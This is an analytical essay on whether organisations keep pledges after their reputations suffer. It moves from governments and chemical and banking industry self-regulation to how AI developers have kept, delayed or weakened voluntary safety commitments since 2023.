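Governments also try to limit the damage with words. Morse and Pratt describe two stages. An accused government first tries to avoid responsibility, either by attacking its accusers as biased or by calling the breach an accident. A government that values the institution accusing it will avoid attacking it and usually plead accident. If people still hold the government responsible, it either plays down the breach or recommits to the rule. Recommitment may involve compensation or outside supervision, so Morse and Pratt expect governments to choose it mainly when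 voters at home are angry.

A poor reputation can prevent a government from excusing its conduct as an accident. European governments often defend sending someone to a country where he risks torture by pointing to improvements in that country's human rights record. Morse and Pratt say that Russia and Morocco never use this defence, presumably because few people would believe them. Governments with bad records may therefore have to either attack their accusers or repair their reputations in more demanding ways.

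Sweden had a good record on human rights when it expelled two Egyptian asylum seekers, Ahmed Agiza and Mohammed Alzery, in December 2001. Egypt had promised to treat them humanely but tortured them. When UN committees found that Sweden had broken its obligations, Sweden did not dispute the facts but argued that Egypt had deceived it and was mainly to blame.

Sweden later did much more. It cancelled the expulsion orders in 2007, agreed to compensate both men in 2008, and gave Agiza permanent residency in 2012. Morse and Pratt attribute this to domestic anger, which grew after a 2004 television programme showed how Swedish police and American agents had treated the men. They also cite a 2012 survey that named the affair Sweden's worst political scandal in 20 years, but this is weak evidence of what moved the government five years earlier. Sweden had also changed government in 2006, and the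 new ministers could apologise without admitting a mistake of their own. This fits Brewster's argument that a new government can repair a reputation more easily than the one that damaged it.

Israel responded differently to two UN bodies that criticised its treatment of Palestinians. It accused the Human Rights Council of bias and in 2013 became the first country not to attend the Council's regular review of its record. At the Committee Against Torture in 2016, its representatives expressed respect for the committee's work. They argued that the law of armed conflict, not the torture convention, applied in the Palestinian territories, and pointed to terrorist attacks and to reforms Israel had already made. Morse and Pratt attribute the difference to Israel having more to lose from damaging the committee than from damaging the Council.

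Morse and Pratt chose the two countries to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not test it. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), they later used survey experiments to find out which defences work. Among Americans, support for punishing a foreign government fell when it denied the accusation or claimed that special circumstances excused its conduct. Attacks on the legitimacy of the law or the institution had no significant effect. An international organisation could fully counteract a denial by contradicting it, but could only partly counteract an excuse. Foreign policy professionals around the world responded similarly. A government can therefore often reduce the penalty without changing its conduct, especially if its excuse is hard to check.

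### Organisations missing from the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from organisations that survived, so it may overstate how often organisations reform. In the American research on false accounts, about half of the firms collapsed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. If 30 of 100 disgraced companies reform and 50 of the other 70 collapse, a researcher who studies only the 50 survivors will find that 60 per cent reformed, although the true figure is 30 per cent.

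Nike and Siemens are famous examples partly because they recovered. They also had valuable businesses to save and enough money to pay for reform. A small supplier with the same record might have closed or changed its name. The figures on repeat offenders have the opposite bias, because a company that reforms after its first offence never appears in them again.

Countries rarely disappear, so the research on debt is less affected by this problem. But it includes only countries that had borrowed from private lenders before they defaulted, which leaves out the poorest countries, because they have never been able to borrow from them.

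Many organisations still make an effort after their reputation is damaged, particularly where their customers, lenders or voters can see the results, so it is hard to believe that organisations generally give up. But the evidence does not settle whether losing a good reputation, by itself, makes an organisation keep its other promises more or less reliably. Siemens also faced prosecutors, Sweden changed its government, and countries in default were usually in an economic crisis. Any of these could change an organisation's conduct even if it cared nothing for its reputation.

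A regulator could help answer the question by checking whether companies keep their published pledges. Suppose it found 400 companies that had broken a pledge, half of them already distrusted and half with good reputations. It would publicise the breaches of a randomly chosen half of each group and otherwise treat all 400 the same. For the next five years, inspectors would make unannounced checks on all of them, including any that changed their name or owner, and record every company that closed.

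The inspectors would have to check both pledges that outsiders can easily observe and pledges they can't. If publicity made distrusted companies keep more of both kinds, that would be strong evidence of repair. If they kept fewer, that would be evidence of giving up. If they kept more of only the easily observed pledges, they would probably be trying just to look reliable.

Few regulators would agree to choose at random which companies to name publicly, but some publicise only the cases in which the fine exceeds a certain amount. Companies fined just above and just below that amount should be much alike. The economist Matthew Johnson used such a cutoff to study press releases about dangerous American workplaces, but he looked mainly at how neighbouring employers reacted. Researchers could use the same method to study what the named companies did afterwards.

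## Whether reputation works without outside checks

Companies in a distrusted industry often make their pledges together. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Outsiders usually can't tell the careful companies in such an industry from the careless ones, so the companies share a reputation, which weakens each one's reason to keep the pledge.

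Suppose a hundred chemical companies of equal size promise to pollute less. One of them would gain 50 by breaking the promise, and the resulting distrust would cost the industry 500. The company would bear only a hundredth of that cost, or 5, so it breaks the promise. If all hundred do the same, each gains 50 and loses 500. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, traces free-riding in such schemes to this sharing of costs. But a company with a fifth of the industry's sales would lose 100 through its own breach, so it has reason to keep its promise whatever the others do.

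Companies suffer for their rivals' mistakes. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King cite research in which a drug recall by one company lowered the value of fifty rivals' shares by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them. Some of these losses may reflect fear of new regulation rather than lost trust. Governments also treat companies alike when they can't tell them apart. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic dumps because it could not find out who had filled them.

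### How newcomers inherit a bad name

Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains why a group's bad name can outlast the people who earned it. In his model, members have a reason to behave well only because customers know something about each member's past. Because this knowledge is incomplete, customers also judge members by how the group has behaved.

Suppose a member can gain 5 a year by cheating, and customers pay a member they trust 20 a year more than one they suspect. Customers learn of past cheating half the time. In a group with a good name, an honest member therefore earns 20 a year from being trusted, and a cheat earns 10 on average. If money loses 10% of its value for each year it is delayed, the honest member's extra 10 a year, starting next year, is worth 90 today. The gains from cheating every year are worth 50 today, so members stay honest.

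Suppose that most members cheated during one bad year. Customers suspect everybody, including newcomers, because they can't tell who has just arrived. Suppose also that it would take seven years for enough of the guilty to leave. A newcomer's honesty earns nothing until then, so its value today falls to about 48. Cheating is still worth 50, so the newcomer cheats. Next year's newcomers face the same seven-year wait and make the same choice, so the group never recovers.

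A short crackdown has no lasting effect either. If the authorities make cheating unprofitable for a single year, members behave honestly that year, but customers remain suspicious and the cheating resumes. Tirole presents this as an example and doesn't claim that every group behaves this way. His assumption that customers can't recognise newcomers fits a large civil service better than an industry with a dozen well-known companies.

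### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had good reason to worry about its collective reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

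In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the programme contained more than a hundred management practices but no targets for results. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. A board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

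King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each factory's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

The programme attracted large, well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But it also attracted companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After 1990 the average non-member's annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while the average member's rose by about 2. Members also fell behind when King and Lenox compared each company with its own part of the industry.

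King and Lenox explain this by free-riding. Membership made a dirty company look like a clean one, and might help it argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. Since nobody checked, a company could get these benefits without spending much on pollution control. Non-members had no such protection, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have drawn critics' attention to them.

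The evidence that members did no better than non-members is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look more polluting than they were.

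Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, comparing members with similar non-members, gave an estimate less than a quarter as large. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is uncertain. A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, which destroy its equipment and injure its staff, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Advice from other members may be enough when a company already wants to improve.

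Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after the Bhopal disaster, and less once Responsible Care had begun. The programme therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation, even though King and Lenox found no sign that it reduced members' emissions. This partly supports the view that organisations protect appearances. But the harm may have lessened because memories of Bhopal faded, or because members really had become safer and investors were right to worry less.

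### When outsiders began to check

By the late 1990s some leaders of the chemical industry admitted that Responsible Care had been disappointing. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported criticism of the programme and Terry Yosie's reply for the industry that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The industry association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

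Third-party certification should have made free-riding harder, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

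The auditors were probably checking the wrong thing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions research, explains that a company had to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress. The certificate did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

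The draft also shows some signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010. This may be because certification takes several years to work, but the recession that ended in June 2009 could also have cut production more at members' plants than elsewhere.

Research on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more encouraging. Its auditors also check systems rather than emissions, yet the two studies rated most systematic in the draft found that certified factories cut pollution more than others. The difference may be that companies usually choose whether to seek ISO certification. Those that seek it may already be more serious about pollution, so customers can learn something about a company from its certificate. When an association requires every member to be certified, customers can't use the certificate to tell serious companies from reluctant ones.

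Nuclear power is a more successful example. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee". King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied the institute and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could also turn to the government, and twice passed its findings about an operator to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

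The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between nuclear companies, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that didn't. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the institute's success came from the regulator. But it does show that a regulator can help without writing the rules. Operators set standards and inspected plants themselves, and the regulator dealt with the few that would not listen.

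### Which companies police themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the role of regulators more directly in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Short and Toffel examined whether factories that promised to police themselves in this way later complied better with clean air law between 1993 and 2003.

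Factories were more likely to keep a promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Both can be true because a threat can get a promise out of a company that has no interest in keeping it, while routine inspections continue after the promise and affect willing and reluctant companies alike. Inspecting competitors also reassures a company that it won't lose business to a rival that saves money by cheating.

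Factories with a history of poor compliance were also significantly less likely to keep their promises, so damaged organisations do seem to become less reliable. But a bad record with a regulator is not quite the same as a bad reputation. Many of these factories may have been unknown to the public, and some may have lacked the money or skill to comply. Still, the finding suggests that regulators should not rely on self-policing to reform the worst offenders.

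### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Companies rarely left Responsible Care, but a group of the world's largest banks abandoned a shared climate pledge within a year. Banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 with UN support. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050, to set targets for 2030 or earlier, and to report progress every year. Membership grew from 43 banks to more than 140.

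American Republicans accused the members of depriving oil and gas companies of funding. In October 2022 the attorneys general of 19 states demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their membership. Texas already restricted state business with companies it considered to be boycotting the oil and gas industry. The banks also worried about antitrust law, since an agreement among competitors to limit lending can look like a cartel. In November 2024, the month Donald Trump won the presidential election, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers under antitrust law over their climate policies.

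| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs left. |
| 20 December 2024 to 7 January 2025 | Wells Fargo left, followed by Citigroup and Bank of America on the same day, then Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase. |
| January 2025 | Canada's six largest banks left. |
| March 2025 | Large Japanese banks began to leave, starting with Sumitomo Mitsui. |
| April 2025 | The remaining members voted to relax the alliance's rules. |
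| July and August 2025 | HSBC left, followed by Barclays and UBS. |
| 27 August 2025 | The alliance suspended its activities and asked members to vote on ending its membership structure. |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance announced that it was closing. |

Banks probably found it easier to leave because others were leaving at about the same time. Suppose campaigners and climate-minded investors have limited time, so the losses they can impose total 60, split equally among the banks that have recently left. Suppose also that each bank that stays loses 20 in business with hostile states. A bank that leaves alone loses 60, so it would do better to stay, but if six leave together, each loses 10 and does better to leave. A pledge that looks stable can therefore collapse quickly once a few members leave, even if the remaining banks care as much about their reputations as before.

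The dates alone don't prove that the banks were trying to spread the blame. Trump's victory put all the American banks under more political pressure to leave at once, and they might have left that winter even if each had expected to face the critics alone. The later departures suggest blame-spreading more strongly. Barclays was under less pressure from Washington than its American rivals, but it left too, saying that most global banks had already gone and that the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work.

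Some US states were punishing banks for keeping their climate pledge. In January 2025 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, dropped reviews of several banks after they had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. This was mostly legal and commercial pressure rather than a reputational penalty, since Texas objected to what the banks had promised, not to their reliability. Others wanted stronger commitments. In April, the alliance's members dropped the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C and allowed a weaker goal of well below 2°C. Triodos, a Dutch ethical bank whose customers cared about the climate, then left because it considered the new rules too weak. The change also failed to keep HSBC, Barclays and UBS in the alliance.

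A global bank can't satisfy both audiences, so it will tend to satisfy the one that can harm it more. A state government can withhold a bond sale from the bank next month, while customers who care about the climate may complain without moving their accounts, as the weak reaction to individual companies' missed climate targets suggests.

Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, which suggested that leaving would not change their policies. But less than three months after it left, Wells Fargo abandoned its target of net zero for the emissions it finances. The alliance may have had little effect on its members' lending anyway. The economists Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to the sectors they had targeted any more than other banks did. The alliance's collapse ended a public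 promise, but it may have had little immediate effect on the climate.

### What gives a group pledge some force

Precise terms make it possible to identify a breach. Nobody could say how much pollution would have violated Responsible Care's code, since each company chose its own goals. But precision also gives a company that can't meet the terms a reason to leave or to press for weaker ones. The banks' pledge was more precise than the chemical companies' code and lasted a much shorter time. A long notice period would have made sudden joint departures harder, though fewer banks might have joined.

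Public reporting is most useful when someone other than the company decides what to report. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because American law required every large chemical plant to disclose its emissions in the same way. They warn that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without comparable figures for non-members, an industry can credit its pledge with improvements that would have happened anyway. The chemical industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period they studied, with reductions among both members and non-members.

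Independent checks need to cover the result the pledge is meant to achieve. Responsible Care suggests that checking management systems is not enough, although nobody has tested what would have happened if its auditors had measured and published emissions. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports that the more effective programmes often use third parties to check compliance. They also have campaigners or the threat of regulation behind them. King and Lenox would also give informed outsiders the power to punish members, because a trade association may go easy on its members or use penalties to settle scores between competitors.

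Expulsion is the hardest of these to use. The chemical association threatened to expel members that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but according to the 2013 draft it had never done so. Antitrust law can limit how far competitors punish each other. An association that expels a large member also loses that member's fees and its own influence over the member. Brewster raises a similar objection to shutting polluters out of environmental treaties.

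In Tirole's model, expulsion from a group deters misconduct only when membership is worth keeping. The group is a firm whose customers don't know which employee made a product. Employees take care because the firm may dismiss them, but the threat is weaker if the firm has a bad name, because their jobs are then worth less. The same reasoning applies to trade associations. Suppose a company could gain 50 by breaking a group pledge, and expulsion would cost it 15 a year from next year onwards, a loss worth 135 today. It keeps the pledge if the chance of expulsion is above 37 per cent. If a scandal reduces the value of membership to 5 a year, worth 45 today, even certain expulsion won't deter it.

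An association therefore needs to be willing to expel members while its reputation is still good. If it waits until a scandal has damaged everyone, its best companies have a reason to leave and its worst have little to fear from being expelled. A regulator's power to fine or close a plant doesn't depend on the association's reputation, so it does not weaken in this way.

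## How far AI developers have kept their safety commitments

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test their models for dangers, guard them against theft and, in some cases, stop developing a model they cannot make safe. Hardly any law required the companies to keep these promises when they made them. Much of the harm they had in mind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would fall on people who are not their customers, and evidence from other industries suggests that markets rarely punish a company for that kind of harm.

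### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed on a set of commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight promises:

1. to test models by trying to make them do harm ("red-teaming"), with help from outside experts;
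2. to share information about risks with governments and other companies;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model;
4. to reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. to help people recognise sound and images made by AI;
6. to publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
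7. to do research on risks to society;
8. to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

In the September 2023 text, the promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than the company's best existing model. OpenAI made a similar distinction in April 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. The government appointed nobody to check whether companies kept their promises.

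The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set out a more demanding pledge. Sixteen organisations signed it in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them. Each also had to publish details of its thresholds before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

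Outsiders could easily check whether a company had published a framework, but they would have much more trouble checking whether a model had crossed a threshold, because each company chose its own thresholds and did most of the testing. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but told Computer Weekly that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes them as commitments to take safety measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. For example, a company may test whether its model could help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. If it could, the company has to strengthen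 its security and block dangerous answers before releasing the model. The strictest version also requires the company to stop training the model until those safeguards are ready. Until a model crosses the threshold, a company can keep a promise to stop without doing anything differently, so keeping it is little evidence that the company would stop when required.

Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law. The California law lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company that doubts it can keep a promise therefore has a new reason to weaken it in advance, because breaking it may now be illegal.

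### What the public record shows

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of whether companies kept their White House commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting staff who might steal its model weights. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.

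The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from promising to publish reports on new models, the companies had not committed to making this information public. A company that protected its model weights very well but did not disclose how would score the same as one that left them unprotected. It might also have good reason not to disclose its defences, since a detailed description could help a thief.

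Other scores look too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produced either. All 16 got a point for reporting what their models could do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

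Vague wording made the promises harder to score. The companies had committed to "advancing privacy", for instance, without saying what that involved. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. If people who have read hundreds of documents disagree about whether a company has kept its word, a customer or journalist will struggle to blame it for a breach.

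It is also impossible to tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the pledge. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 and published a safety report on it in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. This is the same selection problem that makes it hard to tell whether alliances change what states do.

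A better test would compare what each company disclosed before and after it signed the pledge, and include similar companies that never signed. A few practices did begin after the pledge. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models. The pledge may have contributed to these agreements, but both companies also wanted influence over future regulation.

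### Which companies published a framework

Signatories of the Seoul pledge had until February 2025 to publish a framework for severe risks. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 of the 20 signatories as having done so. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

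An earlier copy of the list also had Nvidia among the companies without a framework, so at least one company published late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares nine AI companies, found that two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026. The index did not cover the other four, so between two and six of the 20 signatories had not published a framework by then.

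The omissions by Mistral and Zhipu are more serious than Inflection's, because both companies were still competing to build the most powerful models. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit and was no longer competing.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in about the ten days before the French summit. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing suggests they did not want to arrive without one. This fits the earlier argument that concern for reputation works best at holding organisations to promises with a date and a result anyone can check.

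### A promise of computing power

OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team is the case closest to a breach. In July 2023 the company set up the team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything near 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups.

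In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise OpenAI had made in July 2023, but it differs in two ways. First, it covers all of OpenAI's computing power, which was growing fast, while the original covered only what the company had in 2023. If that power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total in the fourth year. Second, "safety efforts" can include much work that the superalignment team never did, such as filtering harmful answers from a chatbot. Altman's version could therefore be more generous than the original or much less so, depending on what OpenAI counts as safety work.

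OpenAI could also say that it still had time, because the four years run until July 2027. Nobody outside the company can check whether it is keeping the promise, since it does not publish how it divides its computing power. If *Fortune*'s sources were right, OpenAI was at least not keeping the promise as its own team understood it. Outsiders learned of this only because insiders talked, when OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Altman apologised for that clause and said the company had never enforced it.

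### Reports and frameworks that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety report on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available.

The White House commitments call for a report on every significant new public release they cover but set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had broken no rule. But members of the public were using the model within days, and for the first three weeks they had no report on what Google's tests had found. It is fairest to call the report late, though a strict reader might call the delay a breach.

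The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is simpler because the company set its own deadline. It brought only a draft framework to the French summit in February 2025, and the draft covered future models, not the ones it was already selling. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, by 10 May. It missed that deadline without a public explanation and published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late.

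xAI's framework was weak as well as late. One of the experts who graded companies for the AI Safety Index found that xAI had no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Anyone who checked only whether xAI had published a framework would count the company as having kept the Seoul pledge.

### Promises the companies rewrote

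OpenAI weakened its framework in April 2025. It said in the new version that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

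OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous capability prevents little harm if it is already widely available. The conditions it attached to the clause would rule out casual use, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. If every developer adopts such a clause, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute warned that clauses of this kind encourage a race to the bottom. The banks' climate alliance fell apart in a similar way, because each departure made the next one easier.

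Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety, made a larger change. In February 2026 it removed the best-known promise in the industry from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor describes the promise, which dated from 2023, as a commitment to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless Anthropic could be certain that the model would be safe. Anthropic may still consider a pause, but its decision will depend partly on what its competitors are doing.

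The old promise was not quite absolute either, since a footnote in the 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. That exception later became part of the main policy. Anthropic made the change openly, and before the old rule had, as far as is publicly known, required it to stop training any model, so it weakened its commitment rather than breaking it.

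### Whether one company should hold back alone

Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If careful companies stopped while others carried on, it wrote in a passage quoted by Futurism, "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose their ability to do safety research, because they would no longer have the most advanced models to study. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to promise to act alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation for the lack of rules that would bind its rivals too.

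Whether Anthropic is right depends largely on whether a pause would influence anyone else. Suppose it would not, and that rivals alone create a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point, but its research subtracts 2 because other companies copy its safeguards. If pausing ended both the models and the research, it would raise the risk from 9 to 10 per cent.

A pause might also persuade governments or rivals to adopt rules that cut the risk, say from 10 per cent to 5. With these invented numbers, Anthropic should pause after all if the chance of persuading them is above one in five. Nobody knows the real chance, and Anthropic has a financial interest in believing that it is low.

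*Futurism* accepts that there may be some truth in Anthropic's argument but calls it a spurious reason to drop the promise, arguing that the company could have kept leading by example, since political climates change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade companies for the AI Safety Index, says that companies once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

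The critics' case is stronger on the value of the promise than on the effects of a pause. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to stop matters most when rivals are not stopping. One of Anthropic's board members contrasted the new policy with being tied to the mast, as Ulysses was when he sailed past the Sirens. But Ulysses had himself tied because he knew he would later want to get free. By removing the promise when it became inconvenient, Anthropic showed that it keeps its promises about future models only as long as it still agrees with them. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn.

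*Futurism* also found the timing suspicious, because on the day of the announcement the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave in, because the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, not the promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and lost the contract.

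### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, ranging from current harms to whistleblower protection. The experts had evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators and decided for themselves how much weight to give each one. The institute averaged their grades on a scale with a maximum of 4.3. The December 2025 scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

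| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
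| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts also complained that frameworks rarely gave numerical thresholds, and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety advisers.

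The institute relies mainly on what companies publish and admits that it has to assume their official reports are true. A company can therefore lose marks for secrecy as well as for poor conduct, as in the research on the White House commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several of the experts are well known for their concern about advanced AI, so a different panel might have graded more leniently. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards. However, the finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

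The index's organisers want to create "reputational pressure". Five of the nine companies answered their questionnaire in 2026, which Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, took as a sign that they care about their grades. But xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh, did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. It may have stopped caring what the panel thought, or its failure to answer may have helped to lower its grade.

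A company that cares only about its grade has little reason not to weaken its promises. Anthropic removed its most important promise between the two editions, yet its overall score fell by just 0.01 and its grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-. The panel had changed slightly and the institute had added two indicators, so small differences mean little. But the reviewers credited Anthropic for a detailed framework with outside reviews of its risk reports. They graded the policy it had in June 2026, and a company can improve such a grade by writing a thorough new policy that promises less than the old one.

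## What breaking or weakening a pledge has cost AI developers

Customers spent more with Anthropic after it dropped its promise to pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when Anthropic made the change, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third.

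Growth this fast could hide a large penalty. If disappointed customers had cost Anthropic 5 per cent of its second-quarter sales, it would have lost about $600 million, but its sales would still have grown by 145 per cent instead of 158. To detect such a loss, researchers would need to compare Anthropic with a similar company that had kept its promise to pause, but its main rivals had weakened theirs too.

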